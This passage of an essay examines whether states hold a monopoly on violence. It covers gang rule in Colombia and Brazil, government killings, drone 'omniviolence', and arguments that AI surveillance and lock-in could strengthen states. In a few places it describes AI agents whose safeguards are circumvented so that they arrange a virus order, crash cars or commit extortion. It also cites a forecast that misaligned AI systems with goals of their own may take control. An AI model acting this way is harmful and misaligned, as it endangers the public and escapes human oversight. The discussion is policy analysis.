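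These studies provide good evidence about policing, but most provide little about the monopoly itself. A city that hires 10% more officers has the same monopoly as before. The Brazilian strikes are more relevant, because the state temporarily lost command of its own enforcers. Even then, the gangs had been armed all along, so the strikes only removed a third party that could punish them for fighting. The strikes were also too short to show what would have happened if the police had never come back. The gangs might have fought for years, or one might have won and imposed its own peace.

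There is some evidence for the second possibility in São Paulo, where one prison gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital, came to dominate the underworld. In *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, Freire (2018) compared São Paulo state with a weighted blend of other Brazilian states. About 20,000 fewer people died than the comparison would predict. The state government had changed its security policies, but Freire also discusses the gang as part of the causal chain. If it was, the reduction in deaths was partly due to a monopoly on violence held by the gang rather than the government.

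### When politicians leave armed groups alone

A state may also choose not to remove its armed rivals even when it can. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) studied Colombia from 1991 to 2006, when paramilitaries (private armies opposed to the left-wing guerrillas) controlled parts of the country. They reasoned that paramilitaries could force people to vote for the politicians these groups preferred, and that those politicians would then have less reason to get rid of the paramilitaries.

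To test this, they used records of attacks to identify municipalities with a strong paramilitary presence. After the main paramilitary federation entered politics in 2001, new parties tied to it gained votes in these places. The authors then ranked senators by the share of their votes from these areas. By May 2009, ten of the top twenty had been arrested or investigated for paramilitary links, though courts had acquitted two of them. Senators who relied more on these areas were also more likely to vote to let President Álvaro Uribe run again. Paramilitaries persisted more where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with similar views, especially where those candidates would otherwise have done badly.

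The authors are cautious about claiming cause, since voters in these areas might have moved towards the paramilitaries' allies for other reasons. They also say there is no direct evidence of a formal coalition between the paramilitaries and Uribe, who extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States. But their account helps explain why Colombia got richer and better educated for a century without the state acquiring a monopoly on violence. It also means that better weapons for the state won't remove a militia that its politicians find useful.

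### More state and more gang rule in Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second city, has a professional bureaucracy, ample tax revenue and about as many police per head as Los Angeles. It also has some 350 neighbourhood gangs, called combos, which sell drugs. Most of them also settle disputes and punish thieves. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) asked whether the combos fill gaps that the state leaves.

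Their test relies on district borders that Medellín redrew in 1987. Each new district got its services from its own police station and municipal offices, so some blocks ended up farther from their headquarters than neighbouring blocks across the border. Over the next three decades the city more than doubled its police per head and raised its security budget about twentyfold, so blocks nearer to a headquarters were more exposed to this growth. The researchers paired blocks on either side of the borders and compared them using a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

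Gangs did more governing on the blocks closer to the state, which suggests they weren't only filling gaps it had left. Residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer, the typical difference, reported 24% more gang governance, such as stopping fights or collecting debts. They also reported about 11% more responses by the state, though that difference could be due to chance. The effect on gang governance was largest where drug sales were likely to be most profitable, and it almost disappeared elsewhere.

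Combo leaders had said in interviews that gangs with profitable corners keep their streets quiet because disorder brings in the police, who frighten customers and seize drugs. They also claimed that governing well won them residents' loyalty, but the survey doesn't support this. Near the drug markets, residents closer to the state trusted both the gang and the state less.

*State-Building in the City* (2026) describes an experiment by the same team. The city picked 80 small areas and, in 40 of them, increased the presence of officials other than police at least tenfold for 20 months. On average, residents barely noticed. Reports of fights and disorder fell by 40% where the state had started out relatively strong, but nothing improved where gangs had started out strong, apparently because officials failed to deliver what they had promised. The researchers had expected the reverse, and they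 warn that the comparison rests on a modest sample.

Medellín's homicide rate fell from about 380 per 100,000 people in 1991 to fewer than 25 in 2019, even though hundreds of armed gangs, called combos, still operate there. The remaining rate is about that of medieval England, so a more complete state monopoly on violence could still reduce it substantially. But the combos' restraint depends partly on the state's ability to hurt them, and Blattman and colleagues suggest that gang rule flourishes under "semi-strong" states, which can threaten gangs but can't eliminate them.

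### People killed by their own governments, and in wars between them

Homicide statistics leave out most of the people whom governments kill. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. That is roughly 70 deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide, higher than Eisner's average homicide rate for any century.

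Rummel collected high and low published estimates and settled on a figure in between, so a few wild guesses could inflate his total. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. When the Soviet archives opened, historians found records of about 800,000 executions and well over a million deaths in the labour camps, and most later totals are under 20 million even with the deportations and famine included. Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia and found them far too high as well. However, Rummel's original total left out the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, for which he later added 38 million deaths. Even if that original total was twice the true one, the rate would still be about 35, as high as the homicide rate in the Middle Ages.

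Wars between states add to this toll. The two world wars killed perhaps 80 million people, some of whom are also in Rummel's count. The comparison with medieval homicide is unfair in one respect, because the medieval figure leaves out wars and massacres. Still, anyone who defends the monopoly by citing the violence that courts prevented also has to count the deaths in the camps.

One reply is that states have reduced violence even when all of this is counted. That depends on the most disputed numbers in the debate. It is true if stateless societies lost 524 people per 100,000 to war each year, but false if the typical figure was closer to the 29 of the Ju/'hoansi.

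Rummel attributed about three quarters of the deaths in his total to four regimes: the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China. He attributed only about 2 million to democracies, and most of those victims were foreigners, many of them killed by bombing. The individual figures are unreliable, but corrections of the kind his critics propose would not close the gap between these regimes and democracies.

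Defenders also note that wars between major powers have been rare since 1945. Aaron Clauset (2018) tested whether this could be luck and estimated that the lull would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance, because very large wars were already so infrequent before 1945. Nuclear deterrence and trade may well have made such wars less likely, but the number of wars alone isn't enough to show this. A monopoly on violence inside each country wouldn't explain a change that came long after most of Europe's states had one.

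### Somalia without a government

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991, and the country had no effective central state for the next fifteen years. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of the dictatorship with the same measures in 2000–2005 and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to 48.5 years, and infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births. Adult literacy and school enrolment fell.

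Few of the 18 measures in his comparison concern violence, and the comparison skips the early 1990s, when civil war and famine killed several hundred thousand people. It also starts from a very low point, since Siad Barre's government had bombed its own city of Hargeisa in 1988. Aid, money from relatives abroad and cheaper medicine would have helped in any case. Somaliland, in the north-west, had also built a working government of its own.

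Leeson answered some of this by comparing Somalia with its neighbours and finding that it had improved relative to them on several measures. He claimed only that a sufficiently predatory state can be worse than none, not that Somalis were better off than they would be under a good government. His claim seems plausible for Barre's Somalia. But many people died in the collapse, and anyone who proposes to replace a bad monopoly with nothing has to count those deaths too.

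### Which kinds of violence fall, and under which states

The evidence that states reduced violence is strongest for killings between private people, especially the fatal quarrels between men that filled the medieval court rolls. These killings have fallen very far, and both the police strikes and the studies of police numbers make it believable that enforcement contributed. Reducing them seems to depend more on having courts and officials who reach the whole population, as Milan's did and Palermo's didn't, than on having a big police force.

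States can also quickly reduce fighting between gangs. They need only be able to make fighting unprofitable, which doesn't require a monopoly on violence. A city can get much of this reduction in violence while gangs still rule its poorer streets, as long as the police keep turning up.

How many people a government kills depends far more on the type of state than on whether it holds a monopoly on violence. Some states with effective control of their territory have homicide rates near 1 per 100,000, while others have murdered millions of people. Governments with limits on their power are mostly in the first group. This evidence gives no reason to think that a monopoly at home makes a state less likely to attack its neighbours.

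## The view that cheap machines will break the monopoly

Courts can punish a killer only if someone finds out who did it. In *Invisible Threats* (2012), the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum imagined a killing that nobody could trace. Someone finds a spider in the shower. It may be a real spider, or it may be a small robot that a business rival bought from a bankrupt military contractor. While the rival is on holiday in Provence, the robot takes a little blood to check that it has the right person, injects a poison, crawls out under the door and destroys itself.

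Blum cited uncertain estimates that insect-sized drones would be in use by 2030. The drones that kill people today are much larger, but most of her argument applies to them too. She developed it with Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution. Wittes and Blum (2015) warned in *The Future of Violence* that governments will lose their legitimacy if they "can no longer protect us from harm". Reason's review of the book, *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*, sums up their advice as worrying less about Big Brother and more about "Little Brothers".

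Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) asks whether new technologies will make the system of states obsolete and answers that it is "hard to see why not". The essay uses "omniviolence" to describe a world where a handful of people can kill a vast number. It takes the word from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who used it in the title of a 2010 book chapter on arms control and limited government.

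### From copied skill to lost obedience

The argument starts with the skill needed to use weapons. Guiding one to a distant target used to take training, but drone software can replace that training, and people can share software. Blum's example is a program for operating drones that MIT developed with Boeing for military use, which became widely available within months. Drone hardware took longer to reach civilians, but by 2012 an untrained person could buy a camera drone for about $300 and fly it from a phone.

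The same software reduces the number of people an attacker needs. Recruits are a weakness for any plotter, because each of them can refuse, talk or turn out to be a police officer. In 2011 American prosecutors charged a 26-year-old physics graduate from Massachusetts with plotting to fly drones full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. The accomplices he recruited were undercover FBI agents. A plotter whose machines did all the work would not need to recruit anyone.

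Distance and anonymity then make punishment less likely. Nautilus retells a scenario from *The Future of Violence* in which a man in Nigeria tricks women and girls into installing software that records them, and then blackmails them. In the real case, the culprit lived in California, where the FBI caught him and a court sentenced him to six years in prison. He might have escaped punishment in a country that lacked the means or the will to prosecute him. Blum compares anonymous weapons to the ring in Plato's *Republic* that makes the shepherd Gyges invisible and helps him murder a king. Most people wouldn't murder anyone even with such a ring, but she points out that one per cent of seven billion people is 70 million.

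Technology also helps catch attackers. When Israeli agents killed the Hamas leader Mahmoud al-Mabhouh in Dubai in 2010, cameras recorded almost the whole operation. Blum accepts that if detection improves as quickly as small drones do, the spiders may be no more dangerous than handguns. She expects weapons to stay ahead of detection at least for a while, because they usually have in the past.

If attackers can strike from anywhere, then in Blum's words "we are all vulnerable—and all menacing". Hobbes's distrustful farmer had to fear only the neighbours who could reach his field. If these machines were widely available, he would have to fear anyone in the world who owned one, and subduing his neighbours would not make him safe.

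The last step in the argument is that a state that can no longer protect its people will eventually lose its right to their obedience. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and Blum applies the same condition to the modern social contract.

This is probably the weakest step. By Blum's own figures, guns are used in 10,000 to 20,000 homicides a year in the United States, yet Americans haven't concluded that they may ignore the law. Danger can also make people more loyal. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

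Blum expects frightened citizens to accept more state surveillance while also buying their own defences and forming networks to watch for offenders and perhaps punish them. A network that punished suspects on its own authority would violate the state's monopoly on violence, though licensed defences would not. Blum doesn't predict that states will disappear, and she notes that earlier announcements of the end of sovereignty were all premature.

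### Three people and nine million drones

The best-known illustration of omniviolence comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who described it to the journalist Sarah Topol for her BuzzFeed article *Attack of the Killer Robots* (Topol, 2016). As Nautilus reports it, three people obtain very small armed quadcopters, program them with pictures of the kind of target they want, and drive them towards New York in three lorries, with about three million in each. Russell speaks of ten million weapons and says that only 5 or 10% have to find a target.

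Three lorries carrying three million drones each would hold nine million, so Russell was rounding up. If 5% of the nine million each killed a different person, 450,000 people would die, and at 10%, 900,000 would. With three attackers, that is between 150,000 and 300,000 deaths per attacker. Blum mentions the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a massacre of similar size in which the killers mostly used machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that about 200,000 people took part.

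| Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | about 200,000 | about 800,000 | 4 |
| 11 September 2001 | 19 | about 3,000 | about 160 |
| Russell's illustration | 3 | 450,000 to 900,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 |

The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had to persuade or force an enormous number of people to kill, but attackers with autonomous weapons would not. Russell says that millions of guns don't matter without a million soldiers, whereas these weapons need only "three guys to write the program and launch". Factory workers also contribute by making the weapons, but nobody asks them to kill anyone, so they have much less reason to refuse.

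The illustration depends on somebody already making such weapons by the million and selling them to strangers. At $300 each, the price of the camera drone in 2012, nine million would cost $2.7 billion. Even at $10 each they would cost $90 million, which few groups of three can spend. Ukraine's factories, supplying a government at war, made far fewer than nine million small attack drones in 2024. Russell told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction", but they become cheap only if a large industry makes them, and presumably armies would have to buy them in bulk first.

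Three million drones would also be a tight fit in a large American trailer. It holds about 110 cubic metres, which leaves each drone a cube about 3.3 centimetres on a side, including packing and any release mechanism. The drones would also have to be released close to their victims. Blum noted that the hard part with tiny drones was keeping them in the air for long while they carried a load.

The attackers would also have to buy, store and load nine million weapons without being detected. Three people can keep a secret more easily than three thousand can, but such a large order would be conspicuous, and a seller, a bank or a customs officer might report it.

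As for defence, Russell allows for 90 or 95% of the drones to fail, which seems generous. But that allowance is most reliable if the drones fail independently, for example by hitting a lamp post or running out of power. Drones that run the same program share its flaws, so many could fail at once. Many people would also go indoors once the attack began, leaving fewer targets for the later drones.

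With a thousandth as many drones, which would cost $2.7 million at $300 each, three people would still kill 450 to 900 others. Only a handful of terrorist attacks have killed as many people. But states have survived attacks on that scale, so whether people would stop relying on the state for protection would depend heavily on how often such attacks happened.

### When the weapon is an AI agent

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect more attackers. He argues that mass killing requires both ability and motive, and that one person seldom has both. Someone who could release a plague is probably a trained biologist with a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. An AI system that guided the loner through the process would give him the biologist's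 ability.

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Amodei thinks such attacks are rare because few people are both able and willing to carry them out, and that AI could make them more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would try to start a plague in any given year if able to. There would be about one attempt every 330 years if 30,000 people had the ability, but 30 attempts a year if 300 million had it. The difference would be even larger if capable people are less inclined to kill than others, as Amodei suspects.

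Past experience gives some reason to think that people willing to carry out such attacks are rarer, or less patient, than this view assumes. Blum observed that chemical and biological attacks had remained very rare although many commentators said the materials were easy to get, and she said she had no good explanation. Amodei considers this gap between what people could do and what they choose to do the best objection to his argument. A biological attack might take months and infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He replies that the motive only has to arise once, and that the hijackers of 2001 were willing to prepare for a long time. Even so, he would bet that no attack will happen immediately after one becomes widely possible.

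The economics writer Noah Smith thinks Amodei doesn't go far enough. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026), he distinguishes chatbots, which can only explain how to do harm, from AI agents, which carry out long tasks themselves. He imagines an angry teenager, Eric, who gets round an agent's safeguards and tells it to find a laboratory that will make a deadly virus and post it to him. Other agents might crash cars or send military units false warnings of an attack. Smith objects that anyone can use these weapons without a licence or monitoring. He compares them to cars, which people can also use for murder but which the economy needs. He also doubts that states will let private companies keep such power.

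Eric still depends on a laboratory, whose staff could refuse the order or report him, but they may not reliably do so. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA fulfilled an order that contained the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

There is little measured evidence of misuse, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the models. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests indicated that AI models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. In Anthropic's published trial of Claude Opus 4 that year, participants wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, but even someone with a convincing plan would still have much to do to produce a working one. Amodei adds that people had already used AI models in attacks, though not biological ones. By late 2026 there was no publicly known case of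 anyone using an AI agent to commit a mass killing.

There is better evidence that AI is used for crime and spying. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Noahpinion's claim that nobody has yet used agents as weapons is true only if theft and blackmail don't count. Amodei also mentions large AI-led cyberattacks for state-sponsored espionage. He is less worried about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

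### Weak states fragment and strong ones watch

*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, predicts that these dangers will break up weak states, while strong ones will survive by watching their citizens closely.

The essay starts from two attacks in June 2025. On 1 June Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo lorries to hit bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. On 13 June Israel launched drones from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before its aircraft arrived. Large countries long assumed that bases far from the border were fairly safe, because an invader would have to fight its way to them. Now a driver who doesn't know what is in his container can carry the weapons across the border.

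These attacks are good evidence that distance gives less protection than it used to. They are weaker evidence about what small groups can do, because governments carried out both. Ukraine's intelligence service prepared its country's operation, which the president said took more than eighteen months. A militia could copy the drones and software much more easily than it could build an organisation like that.

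The New Atlantis predicts that the fragile states of the Middle East and Africa will contain grey zones, where a government exists in name but doesn't keep order. Companies backed by great powers might rule some of these zones, as the Hudson's Bay Company once ruled much of what is now Canada. Local warlords with drones might rule others. Part of this already happens without autonomous weapons, as it did in Culiacán in 2019. Weak governments can buy cheap drones too, so the forecast holds only if rebels gain more from them than governments do.

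The essay predicts that Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will adapt. Their governments would use AI to scan messages, study what people read, and identify discontent before anyone acted on it. They would keep a file on everyone in their territory. The essay compares this to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which lost much of Europe but became more centralised and purposeful. According to the essay, liberals who call the result a police state "will be right". It ends with the question of whether people inside such states would really be better off than people in the lawless areas outside.

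An essay in Nautilus considers a similar remedy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", which would monitor everyone all the time. Because officials could abuse such a system, the essay suggests that a fair superintelligent algorithm might govern in their place, though it calls this idea fantastical.

Surveillance answers the part of the argument that relies on attackers staying anonymous. If the police can trace a drone to its sender, they can punish him, and others will expect the same. Stopping him beforehand is much harder. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, and a program judges people correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 99 of the plotters and about a million innocent people. The police could not investigate them all properly, and a government that arrested them without investigation would be far more dangerous to most citizens than the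 plotters were.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Cheap weapons have spread around the world before, and states survived. The American scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has written the history of two such weapons, dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Her *Power to the People* (2020) treats today's robots and AI as the latest case of an old trend. A later summary, *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, contrasts closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments could restrict because they were expensive and secret, with open ones that ordinary people can buy. She puts small drones in the same class as dynamite.

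Alfred Nobel developed dynamite for civil engineering in the 1860s, but revolutionaries soon used it as a weapon. Members of the People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020), a review of Cronin's book, reports that most of the 1,291 bombings Cronin counted took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. Regulation reduced the bombings in Europe. The United States regulated less, and anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934. But dynamite didn't bring down the state in Europe or the United States. In Russia, Alexander's son took the throne at once and gave the political police more power.

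The Kalashnikov had greater political effects. It is light, simple and reliable, and factories in the Soviet bloc, Egypt and China made it easy to get. Hammes says it made insurgents at least equal to government troops in close fighting, which was a big advantage because the insurgents usually chose when to attack. Some insurgents won, including those in Mozambique, where the flag has a Kalashnikov on it to commemorate the war that ended Portuguese rule in 1975. They then founded a state that claimed the same monopoly on force as the colonial government had.

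Cronin herself is less reassured by this history than those who raise the objection. She writes that raising a force, striking at a distance and coordinating complex systems once took a national army, but that individuals and small groups can now do all three. According to her book's abstract, states are failing to stop the flow of such weapons.

People who expect the monopoly to break reply that the older weapons needed people to wield them. A rebel leader with ten thousand rifles needs ten thousand people willing to carry them, and they will want food, pay and some say in what they fight for. The New Atlantis draws this contrast when it says the new attackers will not be "insurgents with ArmaLites and Kalashnikovs". If machines do the fighting, a leader whose cause appeals to almost nobody could still field a large force.

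This reply works well for the Kalashnikov but less well for dynamite, which already let one person kill many. But someone usually had to carry the bomb to the target. The man whose bomb killed the tsar died of his wounds the same day, so his group needed a new volunteer for each attack of that kind. A drone's owner can survive and attack again the next night. If the police can't find them, a few drone owners could keep up a campaign that would have required hundreds of bombers in the 1880s.

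But such a campaign would not enable the attackers to govern. Mozambique's rebels had thousands of members, who could staff offices and collect taxes after they won. Three people with a warehouse full of drones could make a city unsafe for everyone, including whoever tried to rule it next. If this happened in enough places, states would lose their monopoly and no one else would gain it. The result would be closer to Hirshleifer's amorphy than to a world of new small states.

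## The view that machines will make the monopoly stronger

People who expect machines to strengthen the monopoly argue first that a government can order far more drones than a few plotters can. They add that AI could find a state's opponents before they organise, and that a state could copy its AI enforcers like any other software, without worrying that they would tire or change sides.

### Turning money into force

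Governments of rich countries collect about a third of what their economies produce, far more than any gang or rebel army can raise. They have never been able to turn all of that money into force, because an army also needs willing recruits. In 2022 the United States Army offered some recruits bonuses of up to $50,000 and still fell about 15,000 short of its target. Armed robots are built from chips and motors, so a government could add them to its forces without persuading more people to enlist.

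As a rough estimate, the contest model implies that a state with a hundred times as many machines as a rebel group would win 99% of what they fight over if decisiveness is 1, and 91% if it is 0.5. Few groups would start a fight if they expected to win so little.

Machines also make each loss easier for a state to bear. In an 1886 poem about the Afghan frontier, Rudyard Kipling complained that "two thousand pounds of education" drops to a ten-rupee jezail, a cheap local musket. Rich states have often abandoned wars like this because their soldiers are expensive to train and their deaths upset voters. If the musket brought down a drone worth a few hundred dollars instead, the state could send another the same day.

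A state has many other things to pay for, though. American officials estimated in 2010 that traffickers took in $19 billion to $29 billion a year from the United States. Mexico's federal budget is roughly twenty times that, but the country spends less than $20 billion a year on its armed forces, so the cartels' income may be as large as the military budget. The government could choose to outspend the cartels many times over, but it hasn't done so yet.

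### From oarsmen to robots

In the argument from military history, the link between mass armies and political rights goes back to the ancient world. An Athenian warship of the fifth century BC had about 170 oarsmen, many of them poor citizens who could vote, and Athens could not have kept its empire without them. In medieval Europe the strongest fighter was an armoured rider with an expensive horse and years of training, and peasants had little say in government. Guns made the number of soldiers important again, and by the time of Napoleon's mass armies a knight in a castle could no longer control a province.

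Weapons later became very expensive, which might have favoured small elites again. But only a productive population could pay for them, and people probably accept higher taxes when they see the state as their own. Democracies also avoid many civil wars, because a movement large enough to win one can usually win an election instead.

If robots both make the weapons and carry them, a government's popularity would no longer determine how large a force it can field. A vote count would also be a less reliable guide to who would win a fight, so a losing party with more robots would have less reason to accept the result. A ruler might be able to ignore a crowd that would have brought down an earlier government.

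History fits this argument only loosely. Flemish townsmen on foot defeated French knights at Courtrai in 1302, and by the sixteenth century infantry with pikes and guns had become central to European armies. Yet over the next two or three centuries, kings in much of Europe grew more powerful. Needing many soldiers evidently doesn't give those soldiers a vote if the ruler can pay or conscript them. The prediction about robots could still be right, because it requires only that the need for soldiers has been one of several restraints on rulers. How strong a restraint it has been depends on how often enforcers have refused orders and what happened when they did.

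### Finding opponents before they organise

Numbers help a state only if it can find its opponents. James C. Scott, an American political scientist, used the word "legibility" for how well a state can see what it wants to govern. States have long used birth registers and tax returns to improve it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that advanced AI would make this kind of surveillance far cheaper. Police now usually review camera footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI model could review all of it as it arrives.

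AI could make surveillance cheaper, mainly by saving labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on well over 100,000 informants. Few governments would pay for that many watchers, but software could do much of their work. A rebel group has to recruit, meet and buy equipment before it can fight, and each of these steps leaves traces. A state that can use those traces to act while the group has only a few members won't need many drones to stop it.

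Cheap monitoring would also affect people who do not plan to rebel. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police tend to overlook this when people do it, but in 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software. A state that noticed every small offence could fully enforce laws that nobody expected it to enforce fully, and could find a reason to arrest almost anyone it wanted to.

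People who want to stay hidden can also use AI. Bullock and colleagues mention false identities and financial structures too complex for ordinary analysis, and they expect an arms race between surveillance and concealment. Electronic payments have made unrecorded trade harder, but cryptocurrencies have created new ways to launder money. The state has an advantage in the physical world, where cameras can still capture a plotter's face and body.

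### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The New Atlantis expects strong states to adopt this kind of surveillance. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks whether they might have to adopt it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

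His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the example, anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and he could hardly have warned them without explaining it. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the students would have worked out the reason. It could have banned glass, but people could still have taken it from old windows.

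Threats of punishment would not be enough either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, a group he calls the apocalyptic residual, would commit mass murder with such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, each able to destroy a city. Halving their number might reduce the danger from inventions of this kind by only 5% or 10%, since for many possible weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough.

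The remaining option is to stop attackers beforehand, which would require a state to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. Every other state would have to do the same, because an attacker could work from any country that refused. The world would therefore also need an authority that could compel those countries to comply. That authority would also have to restrain governments when a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, which no police force can do.

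Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means today's combination of limited policing, weak global governance and widely varied human motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

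If Bostrom's scenario is right, a state needs far more than Weber's monopoly, which it can hold even while many people commit murder. Its control would have to be almost perfect in practice, because a single successful crime of certain kinds would be a catastrophe.

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a figure he assumes rather than predicts, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. At that price, a country of 50 million people could watch everyone for $7 billion a year, and monitoring the whole world would cost less than half of what it spends on its armed forces. Cost therefore probably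 won't prevent such surveillance.

### Objections to universal monitoring

False alarms would remain a problem. Bostrom expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after several cities had been destroyed, but the 99% accurate program in the earlier example would flag about ten thousand. An officer who could look through the camera in a suspect's tag might clear most of them within minutes. That makes the tag more practical than a list of suspects, but it would also let any officer look into anyone's home.

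Bostrom himself says that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority force its opinions on everyone else. A world government could be a single point of failure, since a bad one might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He also notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Critics who read the paper as a plain call for total surveillance miss that he gives no overall verdict on whether the world should move in this direction.

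The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The case for monitoring weakens roughly in proportion to doubt about the hypothesis. If there is no "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, people would bear all the risks of the monitoring system and gain only ordinary crime prevention.

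Bostrom says that waiting to see a black ball before building the system could leave too little time, because the warning could come only hours or days ahead and the system would take years to build. A government could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he accepts that this too would make oppression more likely, because a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

Narrower measures would address some of the danger with far fewer drawbacks. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. This wouldn't help if the dangerous ingredients were as common as glass, but nobody has yet found a weapon like that.

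### Institutions that could outlast their founders

A surveillance state run by people has to replace its staff every generation, and the new staff may not believe what the old ones did. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman claim that if AI could do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any person, people could build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

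The argument begins with what has ended past regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich after twelve years. Other regimes changed when a leader died, when new technology changed people's values, or when their own supporters turned on them. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems don't age, and a ruler whose soldiers and officials were loyal machines would not depend on human supporters who could turn against the regime.

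For the goals to last, the institution has to store them without errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage in some period, and that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to another more likely. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about one in 3,400. With five copies it is about one in 100,000. The institution can repair the damaged copies and begin the next period with a clean set. If it keeps the copies on different continents, an earthquake can't destroy them all.

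Even a perfectly stored instruction, such as one to preserve democracy, may be unclear in a situation that its writers never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors propose also storing an AI system that has learned in great detail what the founders meant. In a hard case, the institution would start fresh copies of that system, tell each one the facts in a different order, and compare their answers. It would also reset its working machines often and test them in simulations that they couldn't tell from real life.

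They are less confident about this part than about storage, because a system's values may change as it learns, and they can't rule out every way this might happen. They also assume that people can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody yet knows how to do for advanced AI. They expect that if people build advanced AI without solving that problem, AI systems with goals of their own will probably end up in charge.

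The argument also assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, so it explains how such a monopoly could last but much less about how anyone would obtain one. On these assumptions, surveillance would be affordable in the long run. *AGI and Lock-in* puts the 2022 price of renting computing power that may match a human brain at about $10 an hour. Watching one person around the clock would then have cost about $88,000 a year, over 600 times Bostrom's $140. According to the same report, computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If that continued, the yearly price would fall to $140 in 11 to 36 years, and much sooner for software that only had to recognise suspicious movements.

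Few people had worked the claim out in detail before *AGI and Lock-in*. Holden Karnofsky relied on it when he argued that this could be the most important century, and he called it a weak point of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He described his own main treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and had only informal notes by Riedel to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues the claim much more fully, but nobody can test its prediction about the next million years. Its more useful claim here is the modest one that a regime whose enforcers were reliable machines would be free of several things that have ended past regimes.

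A permanent institution need not be oppressive, since the same methods could protect a constitution under which people still vote and change the laws. But the founders would decide how much later generations could change, and those generations could not overthrow the institution if the founders chose badly.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

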